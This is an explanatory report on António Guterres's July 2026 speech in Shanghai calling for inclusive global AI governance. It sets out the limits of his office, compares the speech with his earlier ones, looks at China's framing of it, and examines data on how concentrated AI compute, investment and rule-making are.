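# António Guterres's call for inclusive global AI governance at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

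## What was the Shanghai conference, and what can a UN Secretary-General do about AI?

On 17 July 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said at the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that artificial intelligence "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China's central government and the city of Shanghai run the conference together every year. In the speech, which the UN published as *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), he set three priorities: AI capacity in developing countries, common safety standards, and environmental sustainability. A Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and can make proposals, convene meetings and issue reports, but cannot make rules for states or companies, so nearly everything Guterres asked for depends on what others decide.

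### The conference

WAIC began in 2018, a year after China published its first national plan for AI. It is a trade fair and research meeting, and in recent years it has also become a diplomatic event. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traces it to domestic industrial policy: Shanghai wanted to become an AI hub, and its plan for 2019–2021 treated the conference as a way to attract talent and companies from abroad. Early editions were best known for their guests. Elon Musk debated Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2019, and former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger spoke at a later one. In 2024 the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Official texts followed, first a Shanghai Declaration and then a 13-point action plan in 2025.

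The 2026 edition, the ninth, ran from 17 to 20 July. Official representatives came from a combined total of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). About 80 countries and organisations, also a combined total, took part in the High-Level Meeting. The previous year's opening drew more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). The diplomatic side of the event had clearly grown, although the 2025 figures cover guests at one ceremony and the 102 total covers delegations over four days.

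The commercial side was still much larger. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported over 400,000 visitors, 1,117 companies and 4,486 exhibits. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended, said in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of specialists' comments, that crowds gathered around humanoid robots in the exhibition hall while officials and academics gave speeches in a separate building across the street.

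The 2026 conference was the first that Xi Jinping, China's president, attended, though he had sent a congratulatory letter to the inaugural one in 2018. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, gave the keynote. Shanghai's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, called the 2026 meeting China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI. Thome also sees a decline in American representation. None of the prominent Western technologists and former officials on her list of past speakers came in 2026.

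According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi gave the keynote at the ceremony on the morning of 17 July. Four guests also spoke: President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand and Guterres. The hosts had thus built the programme around their own head of state, and Guterres did not open the conference.

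The official Chinese accounts combine the guests' remarks, so they need careful reading. The ministry says all four commended China's contributions and echoed Xi's proposals. *Roundup* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the national leaders and Guterres all called China's leadership essential. Guterres's wording in the UN text is more guarded: "China has an essential role to play – and so do all of us." Among the other guests, Anutin came closest to Guterres's theme. According to Xinhua, he said emerging economies must contribute to the AI future and not merely consume technology from elsewhere.

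In his speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings (including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. Guterres toured a MAZU exhibit the same morning and spoke at a meteorological forum in the afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*. He also met Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Guterres had no comparable package to announce because of how governments designed his office.

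### What the office allows

The Secretary-General has few formal powers. Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, makes him the UN's "chief administrative officer". He appoints the staff, carries out tasks that the main UN bodies give him, and reports every year to the General Assembly, where all member states sit. Under Article 99, he can bring any matter to the Security Council that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. Article 100 forbids him to seek or take instructions from any government, including one that hosts him. None of these articles lets him legislate, tax, inspect a company or order a government to do anything.

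In practice the job is larger than that, because people listen to whoever holds it. The United Nations describes the Secretary-General as "equal parts diplomat and advocate, civil servant and CEO", and he chairs a board of the heads of all UN agencies, funds and programmes, which meets twice a year. *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, puts his staff at more than 31,000. It credits Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, with successfully pushing forward the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. That is probably the best precedent for what Guterres was attempting, because years of persuasion ended in a treaty that governments negotiated and joined.

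The same guide also describes cases where pressure limited what a Secretary-General could do. In 2016 Ban removed a Saudi-led coalition from a list of groups that had exploited children, after threats to defund humanitarian operations. In 2017 the United States blocked Guterres's choice of envoy to Libya, although the Charter leaves such appointments to him. Stephen Schlesinger, a UN specialist quoted by CFR, says that a Secretary-General cannot succeed if he or she alienates the United States, historically the UN's largest funder. This constraint is awkward for Guterres on AI because many of the companies he wants to influence are American.

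Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, Guterres could tell the Security Council that some use of AI threatens international peace. The Council's resolutions can bind states, but the United States and China are permanent members, and either could veto a resolution.

A "call" in a speech like this is therefore a request, backed by publicity and a large staff. Its success depends on whom he is asking and how much he is asking of them. He reported that more than 20 governments had accepted his earlier invitation to nominate centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building, which requires little of them. He also said he would soon recommend a Global Fund for AI, which someone would have to pay for. Finally, he called on every major AI company to disclose the environmental footprint of its systems. He has no authority over these companies, so he must rely on embarrassment, pressure from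 customers, or governments passing laws.

Guterres also had little time left, as his second term ends on 31 December 2026. On 4 December, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) that the Security Council had held ten straw polls without settling on a successor. His successor will inherit the requests but can drop them.

### Resolutions and treaties

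Guterres rested much of his case on the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. All 193 member states have one vote each in the Assembly and none has a veto, but Article 10 of the United Nations Charter gives it the power to "make recommendations", such as the resolution that adopted the compact. According to the UN's guide for students, *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, Assembly resolutions do not legally bind member states, and only Security Council resolutions have the potential to.

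Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* lists the few exceptions as the UN's regular budget, elections to UN councils, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. Members must pay the budget shares the Assembly assigns them, and a state two full years behind can lose its vote. In principle, the Assembly could put some AI spending into the regular budget and oblige every member to contribute. But budget questions need a two-thirds majority, and the UN is already dealing with deep cuts in American funding, so any new fund seems more likely to rely on voluntary contributions.

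Governments spend weeks negotiating texts that do not bind them partly because other governments will quote those texts back at them. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), from a group that promotes the UN in the United States, says that the resolutions carry "political and moral clout". Consensus adds to that clout. By the UN's count, the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions without a vote, on the theory that states are more likely to carry out what they have agreed to. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a government can let a text through while disliking parts of it and put its reservations on record.

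The Assembly can also act without binding anyone, by commissioning studies or, under Article 22, setting up new bodies. Through this kind of action, the Global Digital Compact led to the two UN bodies Guterres cited in Shanghai: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence.

The Samoa Ombudsman's *Definition of key terms* (2022), which draws on the UN's treaty guide, lists four conditions for a treaty: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the text, and the text is in writing. The Compact does not meet the first condition. Even with a treaty, agreeing on the wording does not bind a country. South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation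 explains that a state must consent through a formal act, such as ratification or a signature that the treaty treats as final, and that the obligations begin only when the treaty enters into force.

To make the safety testing that Guterres favours compulsory by treaty, governments would have to negotiate and adopt a text, and enough states would have to ratify it, usually through their legislatures, for it to take effect. Because treaties of this sort bind states rather than companies, each member would then need domestic law to impose the rules on companies in its territory. A country that stayed out would have no obligations under the treaty, and the rules would apply to its companies only where they did business in member countries.

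### Four terms

*Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. When someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter, their phone sends the request to a data centre, where the chips produce the answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary, lists compute, better algorithms and larger datasets as drivers of recent progress.

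An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and adapt. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. A hospital could download such a model, train it further on medical notes in the local language, and keep patients' records on its own machines. With a closed model, it would have to send its questions to the developer's service. Guterres and Xi both used the looser term "open source", which strictly also covers the code and data behind a model. Ng and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, that US models are largely closed, while the Chinese company Moonshot timed the release of its open model Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference.

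A country can download Kimi K3 for free, but it still has to pay for the compute to run it. Moonshot said the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it fills 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The system behind a leading chatbot's most expensive subscription is usually one, unlike the small program that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. A model can lose the label within months as more capable models are released.

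*Capacity building* means helping a country acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to build, adapt and regulate AI. For example, an agriculture ministry that wants an app to identify crop diseases from photographs needs engineers, thousands of labelled pictures of local crops, computing time, and an official who can check whether the advice is sound. Xi's 5,000 training places would help with the people, but the ministry would still have to find the pictures and computing time.

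### From the Compact to the speech

- **September 2024.** The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, with China's support.
- **July 2025.** At that year's WAIC, China proposes a world organisation for AI cooperation.
- **December 2025.** The United States launches Pax Silica, a partnership with allies on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.
- **May 2026.** President Donald Trump visits Beijing. China and the United States afterwards agree to hold a dialogue on AI, which Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes as the first government-level AI talks under the Trump administration.
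- **6–7 July 2026.** The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- **16 July 2026.** In Shanghai, 29 countries sign the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- **17 July 2026.** Xi gives the keynote at WAIC, and Guterres speaks at the same ceremony.

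## What did Guterres say in Shanghai?

The UN's published text of the speech, *Secretary-General: Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), is about 850 words long. In the first half, Guterres described what AI could do for poorer countries and why it might not, then asked for support for two UN projects. In the second half, he set out his three priorities and closed with a question about inequality and power.

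### From "a seat at the table" to the closing question

Guterres began by saying that AI can be humanity's greatest opportunity this century and could become one of its greatest risks. He thanked China, praised the Global AI Governance Initiative (principles Xi put forward in 2023) and briefly praised WAICO. He then credited the Global Digital Compact with the principle that all humanity must shape a technology that will shape its future.

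Guterres then said that a handful of countries or companies cannot *govern* such technology. People often paraphrase this line wrongly, replacing "govern" with the looser "control". Digital Watch's *India hosts AI Impact Summit as UN chief urges shared AI rules* (2026) also uses "control" in its summary of a speech he gave in February, although he did not use the word there either. Zhang's *关于AI发展，联合国秘书长古特雷斯在中国展台看到了什么* (2026), a Chinese report on his visit for the business outlet Yicai, uses a verb closer to "dominate". UN News' *Guterres* (2026) keeps "governed" but uses "handful" once, where Guterres used it twice.

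Governing AI means making the rules for it, while controlling it can also mean owning the models and chips. A company could own its model outright and still follow safety rules that 193 countries had agreed on. Going by the published wording, Guterres was asking for a share in making the rules. Later in the speech he complained that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated, but he proposed building up capacity elsewhere rather than taking any away from those who have it.

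Guterres said that every nation needs "a seat at the table", meaning the Global Dialogue. In the UN's published text, the table "has now been built", but in its unofficial machine transcript, it "is now being built". The speech-recognition software, which rendered WAICO as "WIKO", may have misheard him, or he may have changed the words at the lectern. The excerpts on the UN's video page, *CHINA / AI CONFERENCE GUTERRES* (2026), end one sentence too early to show which he said. "Being built" seems the better description, since the Dialogue had met only once, earlier that month.

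The middle of the speech is about development. Guterres said AI could speed up medical research, improve schools and farming, and create jobs. He thought this might amount to a "quantum leap" towards the Sustainable Development Goals, UN members' 2030 targets on poverty, health and other issues, but not if AI repeated old injustices. He said a third of humanity is still offline and many countries lack infrastructure and energy. Private investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, while many developing countries receive "just a trickle".

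He then asked for "full support" for both the UN-supported network of AI capacity-building centres (the Capacity Network) and the Global Fund for AI. He had not yet formally proposed how the fund would work.

The first of Guterres's three priorities was capacity. He wanted every country to shape AI with its own skills, data and languages, and said this would take open models, affordable computing power and training. He did not say who should supply the computing power, which is probably the most expensive of these.

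On safety, he asked for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility, because AI systems that operate across borders need shared standards. He also wanted governance based on international law, human control over life-and-death decisions, and proof that an AI system is safe before any child uses it, and he devoted one sentence to human rights.

Sustainability was the only topic on which Guterres specified who should do what by when. He called on every major AI company to disclose the full environmental footprint of its systems and power them with renewables by 2030. He also called on governments to follow the countries that already require data centres to use more renewable power each year, and to include clean power for AI in their national energy plans.

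He closed by asking whether AI would reduce inequalities or reinforce them, whether it would concentrate power or expand opportunity, and whether progress would reach every country or only those "at the front of the pack". He did not name those countries, but China is one of them on almost any measure, so the question applied to his hosts too.

### What had changed since New Delhi and Geneva

Guterres had already given two major speeches on AI in 2026. On 19 February he spoke at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, about 500 words). On 6 July he opened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva with a much longer speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The Geneva speech's four priorities were safety, "red lines" (by which he meant human rights), capacity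 and transparency.

| Subject | New Delhi, February | Geneva, 6 July | Shanghai, 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | "a handful of countries" and "the whims of a few billionaires" | A handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent | A handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI |
| Human rights | One of the tasks of the coming Dialogue | Second of four priorities | One sentence, under safety |
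| Children | One sentence | A pledge with three rules for companies | One sentence |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing | A ban under international law | Human control over life-and-death decisions |
| False information | Nothing specific | One of three scientific warnings | Nothing |
| Energy and water | A switch to clean power, with no date | Disclosure, and renewables by 2030 | The same, plus a request to governments |
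| Global Fund for AI | A target of $3 billion | No figure | No figure |

Human rights was the topic Guterres cut back most in Shanghai compared with his Geneva remarks. In Geneva, he called human rights "not negotiable" and said that AI must never entrench discrimination. He also said that machines can inform high-stakes decisions, including those in justice, healthcare and policing, but a human must make them and answer for the result. In Shanghai, the equivalent rule covered only life-and-death decisions. For example, if software flagged someone as a security risk, the Geneva rule would require a police officer to make the decision to detain them and answer for it. The Shanghai rule would not apply, because nobody's life would depend on that decision.

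The sustainability priority in Guterres's Shanghai speech is mostly a new name for what he called "transparency" in Geneva, where he asked companies to disclose their carbon, water and land use and to run on renewables by 2030. He had launched that appeal two weeks earlier as the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. In Shanghai he added a request to governments and presented China as the main example to follow.

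Guterres moved capacity from third place to first, which suited a conference where Xi was promising training to developing countries. His case for the Global Fund was less pointed than in New Delhi, where he had said that $3 billion was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, and a small price for something that would also benefit AI companies. The Statesman's *AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few billionaires'* (2026) took this as an appeal to the companies to contribute, and listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google among those attending. In Shanghai he mentioned neither the sum nor the billionaires.

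Some of this is because the Shanghai speech was shorter. Geneva was the UN's own meeting, so Guterres could speak for longer there. In Shanghai he was one of four guests speaking at a ceremony centered on Xi, though he still named China in eight places.

### The credits to China, and the silences

In the order of the published text, Guterres:

- thanked China for bringing the participants together;
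- described Xi's 2023 initiative as a strong message of Chinese "commitment and leadership", with WAICO as its continuation;
- noted that the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact with China's full support;
- gave China "an essential role" in making AI a force for inclusion;
- named China among the countries that had nominated centres to the Capacity Network;
- said that China helped advance the first General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building;
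- called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success";
- said that "mainly China" already requires data centres to use more renewable power every year.

The first six are fairly ordinary courtesies or statements of fact, except for the half-sentence on WAICO. The last two are judgements on Chinese policy, and in the final one Guterres then asked all governments to do the same as China.

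Guterres did not mention the United States, censorship or surveillance in Shanghai, New Delhi or Geneva. The Shanghai venue alone therefore does not explain the omissions, although censorship and surveillance are awkward subjects in China, where the state practises both on a large scale. The omissions specific to Shanghai were subjects he had spoken about eleven days earlier: AI-generated lies, the use of AI in policing, the ban on "killer robots", and the demand that those who build AI be accountable for it.

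### A guest's manners or a change of position?

There is a good case that Guterres was simply being a polite guest. He had praised China in similar terms in Tianjin in August 2025, when he called it "a fundamental pillar of the multilateral system" (Euronews, 2025). He had also made his complaint about concentrated power at a workshop in Shanghai in September 2024, which China co-hosted. UN Geneva's *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024) reported that he said AI capacities were concentrated in a handful of companies "and even fewer countries".

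He also gently raised human rights with Xi on the day of the speech. According to the United Nations deputy spokesman, he asked for balance among the organisation's three pillars (peace and security, sustainable development and human rights) and offered closer cooperation with China on all of them.

Better evidence comes from 24 November, four months later, when Guterres addressed the Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, and asked for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. He also warned about AI-driven falsehoods and called the concentration of power in a handful of countries and companies worrisome. The address covered most of what he had left out in Shanghai. Xinhua's account does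 not mention human rights, but the agency may have chosen to leave them out.

The main evidence for a shift is Guterres's praise of Chinese policy. In New Delhi, he congratulated India on organising a summit and said that meeting there had special meaning, but he did not recommend any Indian policy to the world. China's open-source strategy is also part of a current political argument. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes Beijing as using "open source" and "inclusive AI" to promote its own vision of global governance. When the Secretary-General calls the strategy a global success, he lends some authority to that argument, whether or not he means to.

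He praised China even more warmly in unscripted remarks. In footage on the UN's page *CHINA / AI METEOROLOGICAL FORUM* (2026), he called the Chinese weather-warning system MAZU "fantastic" and China's cooperation with other countries "beautiful". He also repeated his demand for disclosure and renewables at the forum.

The Chinese hosts make the strongest claims of a shift. In *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that Guterres "fully endorses" the important propositions in Xi's keynote. According to the ministry's account of his meeting with Xi, *President Xi Jinping Meets with United Nations Secretary General António Guterres* (2026), he called China's record "truly admirable" and promised to resist "domineering and bullying practices". In the UN's much drier, four-sentence version, *CHINA / GUTERRES XI JINPING* (2026),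 he thanked Xi for China's support and they discussed the three pillars, reform of international institutions, AI, climate and other matters.

The published speech does not support "fully endorses" either. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of his keynote, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint usually aimed at American export controls. Guterres made no such request. Both men warned against historical injustice, but that is a common theme in UN debates on development.

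On balance, the guest reading fits better. His main requests were much the same before, during and after the visit, and most of the missing themes returned once he was back in New York. The praise still had a drawback, because others could choose which parts to use. CCTV News' *独家视频丨古特雷斯：人工智能可以成为21世纪人类最大机遇* (2026), a clip from Chinese state television, includes the thanks to China, the lines on Xi's initiative and WAICO, and China's essential role, but omits the warning about risk, the "handful" line and human rights. The UN's own video editors did nearly the opposite and left out WAICO, the open-source praise and "mainly China". Chinese readers could still find the fuller message, since Zhang reported the risks, the inequality and all three priorities.

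### The Chair's Statement

The organisers issued a 15-point text in the conference's name, which Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) printed in full. A chair's statement is normally the host's summary, and governments do not have to agree to it line by line. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) carried this one at 06:16 GMT on 17 July, early afternoon in Shanghai on the day of the speech, so the organisers had probably written it before Guterres spoke. It is therefore better evidence of how far his agenda already overlapped with China's than of whether he persuaded anyone.

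Of Guterres's themes, capacity building received the most support from the organisers. They wanted to give it "prominence" in global AI governance, supported open source, and called for countries to carry out the General Assembly resolution that he had credited China with advancing. They did not mention the Capacity Network or the Global Fund for AI, the two initiatives he had asked the audience to support, and did not promise developing countries affordable computing power.

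The organisers gave safety more space than Guterres did, and in places more detail. They said that AI must always stay under human control, that leading companies should put guardrails on their large models, and that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) need clear limits on what they may decide. They also said countries should recognise one another's standards, which is close to his call for cross-border standards. But they did not call for common testing, and they did not mention children or human rights, only the rights of workers, data owners and countries.

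The organisers' proposals on sustainability overlapped little with Guterres's. They proposed monitoring AI's energy use and environmental impact, and building large computing clusters in regions rich in new energy sources. They did not ask companies to disclose anything and set no date for adopting renewables.

They backed the "central role" of the UN and supported the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in playing "their due roles", but did not say what those roles were. They also called for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI. Like Guterres, who made a similar complaint, they did not say who holds too much power.

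## Is AI in the hands of a handful of countries and companies?

If power over AI means the ability to make advanced systems, the United States has most of it, with China a distant second, and a few companies hold most of the American share. Far more people and countries use AI than make it, and the evidence on who sets the rules is mixed. Guterres's claim about concentrated computing power is the best supported of the factual claims in his speech, while his figure of a third of humanity offline is out of date.

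### Compute

In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was everywhere else, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). A cluster, or AI supercomputer, is a large group of chips wired together so that developers can use them as one machine.

The Panel's shares cover only known clusters. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset the research institute Epoch AI now publishes. The dataset's compilers, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, estimate in *GPU Clusters* (2025) that they had found only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025, because companies report their machines unevenly. They still think the overall distribution is broadly representative. China's clusters are the hardest to count, and staff at the Federal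 Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The shares also show where machines are located, not who uses them, since a company in Nairobi can rent a machine in Virginia. They are old, too. Epoch AI dates them to May 2025, and world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the world had about four times as much compute when Guterres spoke as in May 2025.

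A newer estimate instead traces AI chips through customs records, which is possible because manufacturers package nearly all advanced ones in Taiwan, and then adds the chips China makes for itself. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% elsewhere. The Taiwanese portal yam News, reporting on the same study, put the US share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%, and China's share of the world's AI chips by number at about 18%. China's share of computing power is lower because its companies rely more on weaker chips, partly because of US export controls.

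Computing power can also be counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because the researchers had to rely on allegations of diverted shipments and evidence of resale inside China. Adding the middle estimate would raise the Chinese share to 7 or 8%.

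| Measure | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI chips, by destination | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | At most 24% |

The estimates for China differ by a factor of three, but all of them put the United States above 70%. The largest data centres show a similar gap. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the roughly 60 largest running or under construction in July. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

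Five companies own the "at least 71%" in the table: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 63% in early 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be from 1 to 2.5 million. But if 660,000 smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, the whole country had about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI was using.

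Taken together, the owners and users come to eight companies, all of them American. For compute, "a handful" is close to literally true.

### Money, models and people

Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and about $9 billion in China. These figures probably understate investment in China, where the state pays for more of the work. They also date quickly. The Scientific Panel cites a $110 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026, about as much as the whole American sector raised in 2024. That round was nearly 37 times the $3 billion that Guterres had sought for the Global Fund for AI earlier that month. He gave no figure for the "trickle" reaching developing countries, but his contrast seems fair.

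Model production is less concentrated than compute. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to Stanford figures that the Scientific Panel reproduces. China's share is about a third, much larger than its share of compute on any of the measures above. Private companies produced 91% of all the models. The count depends on what its compilers consider notable, and it gives specialised and frontier models equal weight. The frontier is more concentrated, and the Panel says that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

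Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

There is less evidence on skilled people, who are harder to trace than chips because they may train in one country and work in another. The Panel says that engineering talent is concentrated in a few firms in a few countries, while Guterres put talent first among the assets of developing countries. Both statements can be true if engineers leave those countries, which would explain why the Panel suggests retention programmes and joint doctorates. The Panel also says that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

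The Panel's evidence on data is mostly about languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. More than 1,000 now have enough speakers, digital use and data for developers to include them properly, so the obstacle for these seems to be investment. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text. These findings support Guterres's worry about exclusion, but they do not show that a few countries or companies own the world's data, a claim with less evidence.

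The supply chain for chips gives a few more countries some control over AI. The Scientific Panel names three companies that each have 80% or more of the world market for one step: ASML of the Netherlands in the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan in making the chips, and Nvidia of the United States in designing them. Neither the United States nor China could easily do without ASML or TSMC.

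*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy, from materials to finished models. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through production on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. By this measure, AI is spread quite widely. But Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link alone gives a government control, and a country that assembles chips for a foreign firm is still far from training a frontier model.

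### Is a third of humanity offline?

When Guterres spoke, the latest estimate came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies. In November 2025, it estimated that 6 billion people were using the internet and 2.2 billion, or about 27% of the world's population, were not (ITU, 2025). A third would have been 2.7 billion, so Guterres overstated the number offline by roughly 500 million.

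His figure fits older data. The ITU originally estimated that 2.6 billion people were offline in both 2023 and 2024, or 33% and 32% of the population. It later revised the 2024 figure down to 2.3 billion. *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026) gives the revised share online as 71%, which leaves 29% offline. The newer count was in use around the UN at the time. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ITU-backed commission of political leaders and executives referred to 2.2 billion people offline at its first meeting on 8 July, nine days before the speech.

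The number has since fallen again. On 3 November the ITU (2026) put it at 2 billion, or 24%, and revised the 2025 figure to 2.1 billion.

The gap in internet access between countries would have given Guterres a stronger argument. In high-income countries, 93% of people are online and 86% are covered by 5G networks, compared with 32% and 4% in low-income countries. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the ITU's affordability target.

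### What open-weight models change

Countries and companies that did not develop an open-weight model can still keep their own copy of it, because the developer cannot take back weights it has published. The Scientific Panel rates outsiders' control over such models as "medium", because outsiders can adapt a model but cannot reproduce it without the training data and methods.

Open-weight models do less to broaden who makes AI. The best ones also come from a few firms, mostly Chinese ones such as Moonshot, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given test score and an open one matching it. The delay hardly matters for an app that identifies crop diseases, but it could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers already have the newest model.

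Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes other countries as facing a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. The open-weight systems are safer against a sudden cut-off, but a country that builds its public services on Moonshot's models still depends on Moonshot to publish the next one.

### Who uses AI, and who sets its rules?

AI use has spread well beyond a handful of countries and companies. The Scientific Panel says that over a billion people, about one in six of those online, use conversational AI every week. Adoption in poorer countries lags far behind, so the benefits are unequal, but this is a different problem from a few countries or companies keeping AI to themselves.

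Rule-making, the subject of Guterres's line about governing AI, is harder to judge. The Panel repeats a 2025 finding by UN Trade and Development that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. If the other 75 or so UN members do take part, they are a minority but many more than a handful. The finding also predates the Global Dialogue, which all 193 members can attend. Countries can also regulate leading models without making them. The European Union's transparency rules for AI took effect on 2 August 2026, as Tanner and colleagues note, though all the countries outside the United States and China together produced only 13 of the previous year's notable models.

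A country can take part in a discussion about AI without deciding anything, however. The United States did not need anyone else's agreement to impose the export controls that help determine how much compute China gets. Companies, rather than governments, make many of the decisions that matter most to users. According to the Panel, they decide much of what goes into the training data, which safeguards a model has, how much risk is too much for release, and who gets access. A parliament can overrule them within its own territory, but checking whether they have complied requires people who can test a frontier model, and most governments do not have them.

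## How does the UN try to give every country a say?

The figure of 118 countries left out of AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by advisers Guterres had appointed. The report sampled international efforts to govern AI and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. The figure counts only membership in the sampled efforts, so some of the 118 governments may have discussed AI elsewhere.

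The UN tries to give every country the "seat at the table" that Guterres spoke of in Shanghai through two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Scientific Panel gives every government, including those that cannot afford their own experts, the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue gives them a yearly meeting to discuss it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the advisers' report with helping to bring about both.

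### The Compact and resolution 79/325

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members committed to creating the Panel and the Dialogue, but they took another eleven months to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), as resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

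The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so the ban on autonomous weapons that Guterres called for in Geneva was outside the Dialogue's scope.

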